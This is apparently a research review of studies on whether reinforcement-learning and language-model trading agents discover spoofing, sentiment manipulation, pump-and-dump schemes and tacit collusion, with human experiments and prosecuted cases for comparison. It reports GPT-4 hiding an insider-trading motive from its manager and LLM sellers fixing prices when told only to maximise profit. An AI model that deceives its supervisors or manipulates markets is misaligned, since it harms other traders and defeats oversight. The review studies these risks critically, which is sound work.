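| Programmed honest trader | 0.000 | $517 | $13,000 |
| Learner without limit orders | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |
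| Learner with adjusted reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Learner with adjusted choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

The recogniser cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds and the imbalance traders' losses by almost 90%. It also eliminated the unguided agent's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when false orders were filled by accident.

The guided agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest trader, and the imbalance traders still lost about 55 times as much as they did to the learner without limit orders. Byrd describes the guided agents as profitable without spoofing, but these figures suggest that they were still misleading the imbalance traders in ways the recogniser had not learned to identify. The recogniser's only examples of spoofing came from variations on a single programmed strategy, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can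 inhibit only behavior that the recogniser detects.

### A trading agent that also writes posts

An agent can also mislead others with words. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a reinforcement learner to a small language model that writes social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the agent outputs two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and one for a mood between −1 and 1. The program converts the mood into words such as "extremely negative" and asks the language model for a post by a stock analyst who feels that way. The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and the agent has no information about what the second number does.

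The simulation replays real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund, covering 45 combinations of stock and day. The only other trader that can react is a sentiment trader, which acts about once a minute. It reads a random sample of recent posts, including the agent's, and classifies each as positive, neutral or negative. It then trades as if the price will follow the prevailing mood. It follows a fixed rule, so it never learns that a source is unreliable.

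The agent averaged a profit of $533 per test without posts and $803 with them, a rise of 50%. It did better with posts in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to shift the mood of its posts to its own advantage.

The evidence for this is weaker than for spoofing. Results varied so much that the $270 increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, if the 180 tests in each condition are treated as independent. Byrd tested the agent on the same hour of trading it had trained on, so the agent may have partly memorised the replayed prices. Byrd also infers manipulation from the profit, without reporting whether the agent posted optimistically when it wanted to sell or pessimistically when it wanted to buy. Comparing the agent's posts with posts of random mood would show whether its choices mattered.

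The sentiment trader's average loss rose only from $17.30 to $19.75, so almost all of the agent's extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, which can't react to price changes. The sentiment trader may have moved the price enough for the agent to trade against those orders on better terms.

The language model did not appear to understand the scheme. It generated one post that accused other traders of a pump and dump (buying a stock, promoting it with false claims and then selling it) and described a sale of 10,000 shares that hadn't happened. Byrd suggests replacing the sentiment trader with one that learns when to trust posts, which would show how much manipulation it takes before readers stop believing the posts.

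### How much the designers supplied

| Study | Supplied by the designers | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The complete spoofing strategy | Whether to use it, in some tests |
| Liu and colleagues | The complete spoofing strategy | Whether to use it, in some tests |
| Gu and colleagues | The false order's size and position | The price of the real sale |
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Manipulative actions and their effects | When to use them |
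| Byrd, on orders | Ordinary actions, the size of bids, and traders who react to imbalance | The sequence of actions that misleads them |
| Byrd, on posts | Control over the mood of posts, and a trader who believes them | Which mood to post and when |

Of these agents, the spoofing agent is the best evidence of emergence, because each of its actions has an honest use and it had to find the harmful sequence by trial and error. This supports the prediction by Cartea and colleagues that an algorithm can learn to spoof without being given an action called spoofing. But Byrd had first used a programmed spoofer to confirm that the agent's six actions were enough to spoof profitably.

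Wang and colleagues programmed the spoofing and let the other traders adapt. Byrd's agent discovered spoofing on its own, but the other traders followed fixed rules. Neither approach shows whether an agent could discover spoofing while its victims were learning to protect themselves.

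## Several learning traders that manipulate together

Most of the manipulating agents described so far had no rivals. Several in one market could move the price further, but each would want to sell before the others.

The main study of this problem is by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with three main groups. A few informed speculators are each large enough to move the price. Positive-feedback investors follow the trend. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints stop them from eliminating it. The speculators can buy heavily together, let the feedback investors carry the price past the asset's fundamental value, and then sell together. They can also sell first and buy back after the price has fallen too far.

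The authors' own summaries give no figures for the size of the bubbles or the speculators' profits. Ohashi's simpler model of feedback trading, with invented numbers, can still show what the speculators gain by acting together and why this is hard to do.

### Too small to manipulate alone

Suppose each share bought raises the price by $0.00001, and feedback traders buy 60,000 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous round. Each share a speculator buys then leads feedback traders to buy 0.6 of a share in the next round, 0.36 in the round after, and 1.5 in total. Buying and reselling a share costs 2 cents in spread and fees.

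A speculator who can afford only 1,000 shares pays 1 cent above the starting price. The price levels off at 2.5 cents above the start, and the speculator's own sale pushes it back down to 1.5 cents above. The gain of half a cent a share is far less than the trading costs, so the speculator loses $15.

When five such speculators buy together, they pay 5 cents above the starting price, wait until the price is 12.5 cents above it, and sell at 7.5 cents above it. Each now gains 2.5 cents a share, or $5 in total after costs. The gain per share grows with the number of shares the group buys, while the cost per share stays the same.

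One speculator with five times the money could do the same thing alone and keep the whole $25. Acting together matters only when something keeps each trader small, such as limited capital or a cap on risk.

### Who sells first

Suppose one of the five sells a round before the others. Its order lowers the price by only 1 cent, so it sells at 11.5 cents above the starting price and makes $45. The feedback traders react to the fall by selling too, and when the other four sell in the next round, they get 6.9 cents above the starting price and each loses $1.

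All five are tempted to sell one round before the others. If each tries to do so, the selling moves earlier and earlier. The plan covers its costs only if they all hold until at least round seven, so speculators who foresee the early selling have no reason to start.

Dou calls this problem time inconsistency, meaning that following the plan stops being in each trader's interest once a large bubble has formed. The other obstacle is weak punishment, because the other traders have few ways to penalise someone who broke the plan if no large bubble forms.

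Repetition gives each trader some reason not to sell early. In the example, selling early is worth an extra $40. If the others responded by never joining another bubble, the early seller would give up $5 at each later opportunity, so the threat deters a trader only if it expects more than eight of them. The others also have to notice the early sale, which changes the price by a cent, and ordinary noise trading can easily hide a change that small.

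### Holding back without an agreement

The same three economists had already studied how trading programs can collude without communicating. The speculators in that study profit by trading too little, unlike manipulators, who trade too much.

Suppose two informed traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and each share bought raises the price by $0.00001. If each buys 25,000 shares, the price rises by 50 cents and they make $12,500 each, which is the largest combined profit possible. But if one buys 37,500 shares while the other still buys 25,000, the price rises by 62.5 cents and the larger buyer makes $14,063. When both compete this way, each buys about 33,300 shares and makes only $11,111.

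In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) replaced such traders with reinforcement learners and found that the learners often kept their profits above the competitive level through two different mechanisms.

One mechanism is a price trigger. The traders cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it moves further than expected, one of them has probably traded too much, and the others respond by trading aggressively, which hurts everyone. The threat of this response keeps orders small. In the example, the greedy order moves the price by an extra 12.5 cents, which the other traders can easily detect if noise usually moves the price by one cent, but not if noise moves it by a dollar. Accordingly, price triggers appeared when noise trading was low and the market contained many investors who don't respond to information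 about the asset.

The other mechanism is a bias in learning and involves no threat. Large orders have more variable results than small ones, so an agent that tries them will sometimes have a run of bad luck, underestimate their value and stop using them. It then gets no new results to correct the underestimate. It does correct overestimates, because it keeps repeating the action and sees worse results. If all the agents discard their aggressive strategies this way, they all earn more.

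In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein calls collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion through the learning bias "artificial stupidity". In Goldstein's chart, the first produces collusive profits when noise is low and the second when noise is high, but neither does at intermediate levels. Under either mechanism, the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information.

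### Agents that react and agents that plan

The collusion study used a basic form of Q-learning, which Goldstein calls reactive. The agent keeps its estimates of each action's value in a table and updates one entry after each action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + ρ × value of the best next action)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on the future. The agent often tries random actions at first, and does so less as its estimates improve.

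Such an agent can learn that a purchase pays off later, but only slowly. Suppose it is rewarded in cash, buys in round one, holds for five rounds and sells in round seven. On the first attempt, the purchase looks like an expense, and only the estimate for the final sale improves. On the second, that improvement reaches the estimate for holding in round six. The improvement takes at least seven attempts to reach the estimate for the purchase, and by then the agent may have stopped buying.

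Planning agents have extra structure that lets them anticipate how an action will change later situations. Goldstein also calls this "coupled Q-learning" but describes the structure only in general terms. If an agent can predict that its purchase will attract feedback traders and that their buying will raise the price, it has a reason to buy before it has ever completed a profitable round trip.

When real news raises the asset's fundamental value, the planners manipulate the price by buying together until it exceeds the new value. They then gradually sell their holdings as the price falls back toward that value, profiting at the expense of the feedback investors. Dou reports that the planners converge on this strategy when feedback trading is strong. According to Goldstein, reactive learners behave differently.

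Because the speculators start by buying on good news, their first trades look like ordinary informed trading. Their later selling is easier to see. In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) describes it as a "crash-like reversal". It can be abrupt because the speculators sell together and provoke feedback traders to sell too. In the earlier example with five speculators, their joint sale lowers the price by 5 cents, and the feedback traders' selling lowers it by another 7.5 cents.

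An agent can manipulate a market without planning. Mizuta's genetic algorithm did so by exploiting trend followers, and Byrd's spoofer did so with ordinary Q-learning. But neither agent had a partner that could sell first.

### What stops the planners from selling early

Dou attributes the planners' restraint to "compounded price-trigger rules" that they learn without communicating. Goldstein says the mechanism resembles the price triggers in the collusion study, but that sustaining a bubble takes more than those triggers.

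A bubble-shaped price path is not enough to prove that the agents sustain the bubble by threatening to punish early sellers. Each agent might have learned separately to buy on good news and sell after a certain rise. The learning bias could also make agents hold longer, if those that once had bad luck with early sales never tried them again. To tell these explanations apart, one could force a trained agent to sell early and watch the others. If they punish it in later bubbles, the threat is real. If they carry on as before, an agent that kept learning might discover that selling early is profitable, and the bubbles could disappear.

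The distinction matters for how lasting the manipulation would be, but less for the feedback investors, who lose money in either case.

### Overpricing without a crash

*The Invisible Handshake* (2025) describes a simpler way for learning agents to raise prices. It models a market maker and a trader who deal with each other repeatedly. Both use basic learning rules such as gradient ascent, making small adjustments in the direction that increases their own wealth. They eventually keep the price above its competitive level, even when the market is very liquid and trades are small.

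Two agents who trade only with each other can't increase their combined cash or shares. But if their wealth includes shares valued at the current price, a higher price makes them both richer on paper. If they hold 1,000 shares each, they each gain $1,000 whenever the price rises by $1, whether or not anyone else would pay that much.

This is closer to tacit collusion than to the manipulation Dou and Goldstein study, because nobody has to draw in trend followers or sell to them at the top. It would count as manipulation under a definition based only on price distortion, but Pirrong's definition also requires intent. It would become much more harmful if an outsider had to pay out money based on the inflated price, such as a lender who accepted the shares as collateral. The agents would then be manipulating a benchmark, regardless of why they had learned to inflate the price.

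Market makers can also overcharge by quoting a wide spread, without distorting the price. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* reports that learning market makers set prices well above competitive levels and that the gap persists after long training. That makes trading expensive for everyone else, but it isn't manipulation, because the market makers profit from the spread and not from moving the price.

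### Do the results carry over to real markets?

At the same conference, in the summer of 2026, Goldstein said that algorithms "indeed manage to achieve this kind of manipulation" (Kitco, *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*, 2026). The evidence comes from simulations, so its relevance depends on whether trading programs would do the same in a real market.

Goldstein argues that this is less of a worry for experiments on programs than for experiments on people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, but programs "do not know the difference between the two". The slides more cautiously describe experiments on programs as "less subject" to the problem.

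The argument is right about one source of error. A Q-learning agent doesn't behave differently because it is being studied, and the same program given the same inputs will make the same choices anywhere. (A language model is different, since it may recognize from the wording of a task that it is being tested.) But a simulation also has to give the program the inputs it would get in a real market. Goldstein says elsewhere in the paper that these algorithms evolve with feedback from their environment, which is made up of other algorithms. If so, even the right program will produce the wrong behavior in the wrong environment. Goldstein also notes that there are no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the simulations against a real market.

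One reason for doubt is that these traders learn with a table of values, and a trading firm would probably use something more powerful. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained neural-network traders in a market with realistic price impact and partly predictable returns. The traders behaved broadly like a rational trader who knew how the market worked, but did less well than that trader would when many of them traded together. Their task was ordinary trading, which should be easier than coordinating a bubble.

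Training can also take a long time. A table with 100 situations and ten actions has 1,000 entries, and trying each one 100 times takes 100,000 decisions. At one decision a second, that is a little over four trading days, but at one a day it is about 400 years. Agents could therefore learn quick manipulations in a live market much more easily than bubbles that last for weeks. The agents' estimates also go out of date as other agents change their strategies.

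A firm can avoid the wait by training in a simulator, but its agent would then learn alongside simulated partners rather than the programs its rivals use. A price trigger works only if the others respond to a deviation in the expected way. Agents that learned together may have settled on matching rules, but there is little reason to expect this of programs that different firms developed separately. The risk of joint manipulation would be greater if many firms bought the same software.

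The scheme's profit depends most on how the victims behave. In the example with five speculators, suppose the feedback traders learn from their losses and buy 50,000 shares for each dollar of price rise instead of 60,000. Their extra buying then only offsets the price impact of the speculators' own trades, so the speculators gain nothing before costs and together lose $100 after costs. A simulation in which the feedback traders never adjust cannot show how long the scheme would remain profitable.

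Two of the three economists have since used theory instead of simulation to study traders who do adjust. In *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), the AI traders have no private information and learn only from prices. The people they trade against have private information and differ in how well they anticipate others. The most sophisticated people always earn more than the AI traders, partly because they trade less aggressively when they expect the AI traders to infer their information from the price. As more AI traders adopt the same learned strategy, each one's profit falls towards zero.

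This is evidence against assuming that learning traders will keep finding easy victims, but it doesn't refute the bubble result. Each AI trader in this model is too small to affect the price, so it can't manipulate the price as the speculators in the other study do. The proof that the AI traders settle on a common strategy also requires their collective behavior to have only a weak effect on what each of them earns, but that effect is strong in a bubble created by a few large traders.

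## What language-model traders do under profit goals

The learning traders in the simulations above had to discover manipulation from the results of their own trades. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, including much of what people have written about markets, so it can already describe a pump and dump, explain why the scheme makes money and name the laws against it. Experiments with reinforcement learners are therefore little help in predicting how a language model will trade.

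This knowledge could make manipulation easier to find. In the noisiest market that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated, it would take about 80,000 attempts to detect the profit from the best two-speed plan. A language model could infer from a description of the market that such a plan might be profitable and try it immediately, but it would be no better at confirming that the plan had worked.

A language model that knows spoofing is a crime may refuse to do it, but if it spoofs anyway, it has a reason to hide it. A Q-learning agent has no concept of spoofing, so it has no reason to refuse or to hide it. The questions for language models are therefore whether they recognise that manipulation would be profitable, whether they manipulate when told only to make money, and whether they report truthfully what they did.

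There is little direct evidence on manipulation by language-model traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on them, cites only one study, Byrd's, in which such a system learned to manipulate a price. In that study, a reinforcement learner chose the mood of the posts and the language model only wrote them.

### The insider-trading test

The best-known experiment with a language-model trader tested insider trading and deception, not manipulation. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trading agent under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, GPT-4 used the tip in the majority of its runs and generally concealed its motive when reporting to its manager. Even the firmest instruction against illegal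 trading did not fully eliminate the behavior.

GPT-4 evidently identified the trade as both profitable and something to conceal. But trading on an insider tip is much easier than manipulating a market. It takes only one purchase, which is profitable however other traders respond. A manipulator has to notice that prices react to its orders, then plan and carry out a sequence of trades.

Later work has not repeated the test closely enough to show a trend. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts, and it refused most of them. Those prompts posed a clear choice between obeying and breaking the law, which may have made refusing easier than when a tip arrives in the middle of a job. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested a different offence by asking twelve models to play the head of a financial firm who could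 use customers' assets to repay the firm's debts.

### Markets where manipulation could not pay

An agent's failure to manipulate is informative only if manipulation would have been profitable. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models explicitly instructed to maximise profit, but fixed the price path in advance. Every accepted order filled completely at the current price and left it unchanged. The agents also had no limit orders to cancel. They could not have profited from moving the price, so the experiment can't show whether they would manipulate the market if it were profitable.

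It does show how well they followed other rules, such as daily price limits and bans on reselling shares bought the same day. For each of the three models in the table, Luo and colleagues planned 150 sessions of 30 decisions each. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Orders rejected, all sessions | Sessions without orders | Orders rejected, sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
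| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | about 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | about 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | about 23% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest rate in the first column largely because a session without orders counts as one without rejections. All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules, but the two groups of sessions used different price paths, which could explain some of the difference. Some orders were also rejected for lack of cash or shares, and the prompt omitted some of the information needed to check an order, so a rejected order may have been a mistake.

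Agents trading real money provide surprisingly little evidence about manipulation. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents set up by users, but they measured herding and losses, not manipulation. In the first group, 3,505 agents running a Qwen model traded cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days in pools where purchases raise the price. But they started with an average of only about 1.4 ether each and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, so a round trip cost more than 4% before any price impact. Most accounts in the second group traded with pretend money at live prices, so their orders had no effect on prices.

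*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave ten GPT-5.2 agents the goal of maximising their final wealth. That goal would suit a study of manipulation, but the paper addressed a different question.

### Recognising the opportunity

Models can often recognise manipulation in a trading record. Luo and colleagues showed them 900 marked records, half of them examples of wash trading, spoofing, pump and dump, churning (excessive repeated trading) or trading near the close to influence the price. In one, a trader had cancelled seven large orders and completed two small trades, and all four models tested identified this as spoofing. In another, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged a trader whose orders appeared next to a churner's.

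The models relied partly on names that revealed the traders' roles. Replacing these names with neutral labels lowered the models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 percentage points. A conventional classifier trained on similar records did better than any of the models.

Spotting another trader's manipulation is still different from noticing an opportunity to manipulate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the second. It placed language models with private information in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. One trader reasoned that others would see the price move and "may update their beliefs". The deceptive first trade in Chakraborty and Yilmaz's model depends on this reaction. But the trader concluded only that its information advantage should last, and did not consider misleading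 the others.

### An order book that reacts

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 trade in a simulated order book. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model saw the book and its own unfilled orders and trades, and could submit new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, holding no more than 30 lots long or short. Haiku traded in 1,440 sessions and Sonnet in 240.

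In some sessions, other traders' quotes reacted to the balance of orders. Under one rule, the quotes dropped by two ticks when the quantity for sale was more than about 2.3 times the quantity bid for. A buyer that triggered this drop with false sell orders could save two ticks on each lot it bought while the quotes stayed down.

Nandi and colleagues looked for several patterns that resemble spoofing, such as a large order near the best price that the agent cancels after trading on the other side. Neither Sonnet nor Haiku produced any of them in any session. The only alerts were for self-matches, where a model's new order traded with its own earlier one. When nothing blocked such orders, self-matches occurred in 10 of Sonnet's 30 market-making sessions and 2 of Haiku's 120. A one-sentence reminder about conduct lowered these figures to 2 of 30 and 1 of 120.

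The self-trading here was probably careless, though trading with oneself can be a form of manipulation. A market maker that raises its bid above an old offer it hasn't cancelled will trade with itself. Neither model detectably changed how often it triggered alerts or how much it traded as a market maker when quotes reacted to orders, so there is no sign that the models were exploiting the reaction.

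This is some evidence that the two models don't spoof during ordinary work, but a weak test of what they would do to make money. Neither task was simply to maximise profit, although the buying task set the kind of position objective that can make spoofing worthwhile. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, the ability most likely to lead them to a manipulative plan. The models had only 12 decisions in which to notice how quotes reacted. Every session also capped the position an account would have if all its orders filled, which limited the size of any false order.

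In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues explained the market and its rules to Sonnet and asked it to devise profitable order schedules that would not trigger alerts. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, objecting that this was spoofing. It therefore recognises the practice and refuses when the request is explicit, at least with this one prompt. The test did not cover what Sonnet would do if it found the opportunity itself while pursuing an innocent-sounding goal.

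Nandi and colleagues tested only two models from one company, with one wording of each prompt, so other companies' models may behave differently.

### Manipulating when assigned to

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) shows that language models can carry out a pump and dump when that is their role. In its simulated stock market, the agents' orders set the price. Two "influencers" had the job of manipulating the price by messaging four followers, two value investors and a contrarian. The share was worth $28. The influencers called it undervalued, the followers bought and repeated the message, and by the third of five rounds the price was $30.80. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and the price fell. The value investors profited by selling at the peak.

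Since the influencers were following instructions, this is evidence that they can manipulate, not that they are inclined to. One of the followers was assigned to be easily influenced, but it wrote privately that it wanted to encourage more buying, "which could drive the price higher". It intended to move the price without being instructed to manipulate, although this is a single remark in a single simulation.

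Lopez-Lira also found that the agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and concluded that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so". Unlike a reinforcement learner trained on profit, which has no other goal, a language model prompted to seek profit also has whatever habits and ethical restraints it acquired in training, so the same objective may produce quite different behavior in different models.

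### Price-fixing under a bare profit goal

The experiments closest to a pure profit objective study collusion. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers took part in an eight-round auction. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its cumulative profit and described the agent as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere. The agents could send each other private messages, but the prompt did not suggest using them to coordinate prices.

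Many did so anyway, with sellers proposing minimum prices and taking turns winning. OpenAI's o3 model rated the game records for illegality on a scale of ten. The share of games scoring at least seven was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 without reasoning and 19% for Grok 3 Beta, the lowest of the 13 models.

These models date from 2025, and the rates depend on the judgement of o3, which was itself one of the models tested (51%). In some of the suspicious deals, the buyer and seller had agreed on their bids in advance, which worked because the auction set the price halfway between the two bids. Still, the results show that many models told only to make money will adopt a strategy that is illegal in most real markets. Fixing a price by agreement takes much less planning than moving it through trades, so the rates can't be used to estimate how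 often models would manipulate a market.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) also gave agents a profit goal, then added pressure or a warning. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers, all running GPT-4.1, could message each other.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
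|---|---|---|
| Profit goal only | $90.52 | $451 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | $86.24 | $365 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 |

The warning lowered prices when it was added alone but had almost no effect when the chief executive's message was also present. Besides adding pressure, that message gave the sellers a new target. It said that management was scoring them on the average price of their completed trades and would decommission any that failed to keep healthy margins. The sellers held out for high prices and, judging from the figures, made about half as many trades. Their profit did not rise, so they were putting average price ahead of profit. Differences in profit between the four conditions are within the margin of error.

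High prices alone are poor evidence of collusion. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) told 11 buyers and 11 sellers to maximise profit and gave them no way to send messages. They ran the market ten times each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The competitive price was $2.00, but in the last four of five rounds the Gemini agents traded at an average of $2.18 to $2.26. The GPT-5.4 agents completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round instead of six, because they kept improving their offers by a cent rather than accepting one. Such stubborn bargaining can look like an agreement to keep prices up. Each agent could trade only one unit per round, so none could buy to resell.

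### What the agents report

A model's honesty about its trading seems to depend on who is reading. GPT-4 hid the insider tip from its manager. Lopez-Lira's influencers warned the market that the shares looked expensive while writing in a private field that they wanted to drive the price down. The sellers in the price-fixing auction stated their plans openly in messages sent only to each other.

A model can make a false statement without lying. In one of Luo and colleagues' earlier sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and declared that its order complied with all the rules. The system was certain to reject the order, so the model had nothing to gain from the claim. It could state the rule but failed to apply it to its own order. Such explanations can still mislead an auditor. Claude Fable, acting in that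 role, approved more of the rejected orders when it could read the trader's reasoning.

Honest reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study of pricing agents in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. No trader in these experiments both manipulated a price on its own initiative and then had to explain itself to a supervisor, so we don't know whether one would confess.

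### Language models as the other traders

Language models may also make manipulation more profitable for others. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) told agents running 14 different models to maximise their earnings in an auction where their own orders set the price. Although the share was always worth 14 units of money, the agents expected recent price rises to continue. A 10% rise in the latest period raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about six percentage points. They were also more likely to sell shares that had gained value than shares that had lost it.

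These are the two habits that make manipulation profitable in the models of Ohashi and of Mei, Wu and Zhou. Some agents wrote that they were deliberately riding a bubble, buying an overpriced share in the hope of selling it before the price fell. This is speculation on a price rise, and it becomes manipulation only when the trader buys in order to cause the rise.

Mispricing varied widely between models. When all the traders ran Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically about 11 units away from the true value of 14. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, it was off by about 0.2. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did not reliably reproduce the large bubbles seen in human markets.

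Trading agents that run on the same model also tend to act together. In Barton and colleagues' first group, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. A manipulator who could trigger buying like that would have more than a thousand buyers to sell to.

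## Evidence from human experiments and real markets

People chase rising prices too, but they can also learn that a manipulator is in the market and adjust for it. Economists have tested how well they do this by paying some participants in experimental markets to distort the price.

### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, 2006) describes the best-known of these experiments. Participants traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each knew one value that the asset did not have. If it was worth 40, for example, some knew that it wasn't worth 0 and others that it wasn't worth 100, so together they had enough information to find the right price. In some sessions, half of the traders had an incentive to raise the price, whatever the asset was worth. The other traders knew that some traders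 had this incentive.

The manipulators' offers were biased upwards, but prices were as accurate as in the sessions without them, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. Suppose bids usually average 38 when the asset is worth 40, and manipulators raise the average to 48. A trader who expects this will sell at 48 instead of taking the bid as a sign that the asset is worth 100. The manipulator then pays 8 too much, and the seller profits by correcting the price.

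This fits the theory of cash-settled futures, in which market makers can cancel out a manipulator's trades if they know which way the manipulator wants to push the price. Here everyone knew the manipulators wanted it higher. Manipulators who lose money can even make prices more accurate. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) cites a model by Hanson and Oprea in which these losses increase informed traders' profits, which encourages people to gather information.

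In *Pricing Accuracy, Liquidity and Trader Behavior with Closing Price Manipulation* (2011), Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš reported a less reassuring result. They rewarded manipulators for moving the closing price, an incentive like those in many real cases. Manipulation made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. Ordinary traders tried to profit by trading against it, as in the earlier experiment, but did not fully offset it. The mere possibility that a manipulator was present also reduced liquidity.

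Timing probably explains part of the difference. A manipulator who cares only about the closing price can wait until the last moments of trading, when other traders have little time to respond.

In both of those experiments, the manipulators had a reason to move the price besides trading profit. *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market* (2009), by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz, tested an ordinary round trip with a computer program as the manipulator. Twelve people traded an asset whose value was either high or low, and only three of them knew which. The program, which had no information about the value, bought a fixed number of shares early in each trading period and sold them later.

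When the asset's value was low, the last price of the period was significantly higher with the program than without it. When the value was high, the program made no significant difference, perhaps because informed traders were already buying. The program's sales therefore did not always undo the effect of its purchases, contrary to the unravelling argument. This lasting effect isn't enough to make the round trip profitable, because profit depends on the average prices the program paid and received. The program followed a fixed rule, so the experiment tested whether manipulation works on people, not whether a program would discover it.

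*Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero, 2026) rebuilt this experiment with simulated people. Each simulated trader has a level of experience and three personality traits, such as resistance to stress, which affect how quickly it trades, how much data it examines and how much risk it takes. The designers chose these links without checking them against real traders. The paper can show that such a model imitates human results, but it adds no evidence about how people respond to manipulation.

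### Cases that regulators prosecuted

Aggarwal and Wu searched the litigation releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1990 to 2001 for cases of stock manipulation and found 142. Most involved small, illiquid stocks on markets such as the OTC Bulletin Board and the Pink Sheets, where companies disclose less and face looser rules than on the main exchanges.

The vast majority of the manipulators tried to raise the price. Lowering it usually means selling short, which the rules make harder, especially for a company's own insiders. The manipulators were typically people who could plausibly have had information, including insiders, brokers, underwriters, large shareholders and market makers. Allen and Gale's theory predicts this, since the scheme works only if others think the buyer may know something.

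Prices rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards, and the manipulators sold at higher prices than they bought. The manipulated stocks had higher returns, volatility and liquidity than similar stocks. Selling prices were higher when trading was more liquid, which Aggarwal and Wu interpret as a sign that manipulators profit when more people are looking for information.

These cases provide little evidence about trade-based manipulation alone, because most of the manipulators also spread rumours or made wash trades. A program that can only buy and sell could not spread rumours, and might not make wash trades.

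A large price rise doesn't guarantee a large profit. Aggarwal and Wu describe a Chinese scheme in which manipulators used about 5.4 billion renminbi to trade shares of China Venture Capital Group, and at one point controlled more than half of the company. The price rose from about 10 renminbi in December 1998 to a peak of 84 in February 2000, then fell to 15 when the scheme collapsed. The main manipulator made between 110 and 169 million renminbi, only 2% to 3% of the money used. Someone who owns half of a company can't easily find buyers for the shares at an inflated price.

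### What prosecuted cases leave out

Prosecuted manipulators are not a random sample of all manipulators. Suppose people manipulate 1,000 small stocks and 1,000 large ones, and the regulator catches 10% of the small-stock cases but only 1% of the large-stock cases. Court records would then contain 100 small-stock cases and 10 large-stock cases. A researcher who ignored the difference in detection would conclude that 91% of manipulation happens in small stocks, when the true figure is 50%.

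Measured profits could be biased in either direction. The cases understate what a skilled manipulator can earn if regulators mainly catch clumsy traders, and overstate it if regulators mainly investigate the largest price jumps.

Aggarwal and Wu acknowledge that their data leave out manipulation that nobody noticed or that the SEC investigated without bringing a case, and opportunities to manipulate that nobody took. They argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons between cases. The omissions would explain the link between liquidity and high selling prices only if people who manipulate liquid stocks were easier to catch, but Aggarwal and Wu think manipulative trades in liquid stocks are easier to hide.

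The argument is weaker for their finding that manipulators sold at higher prices than they paid. The SEC is more likely to notice a manipulation that makes the price rise sharply and then collapse than one where the manipulator barely moved the price or sold at a loss. The sample may therefore contain mostly attempts that worked, in which case it can't show how often the unravelling argument holds.

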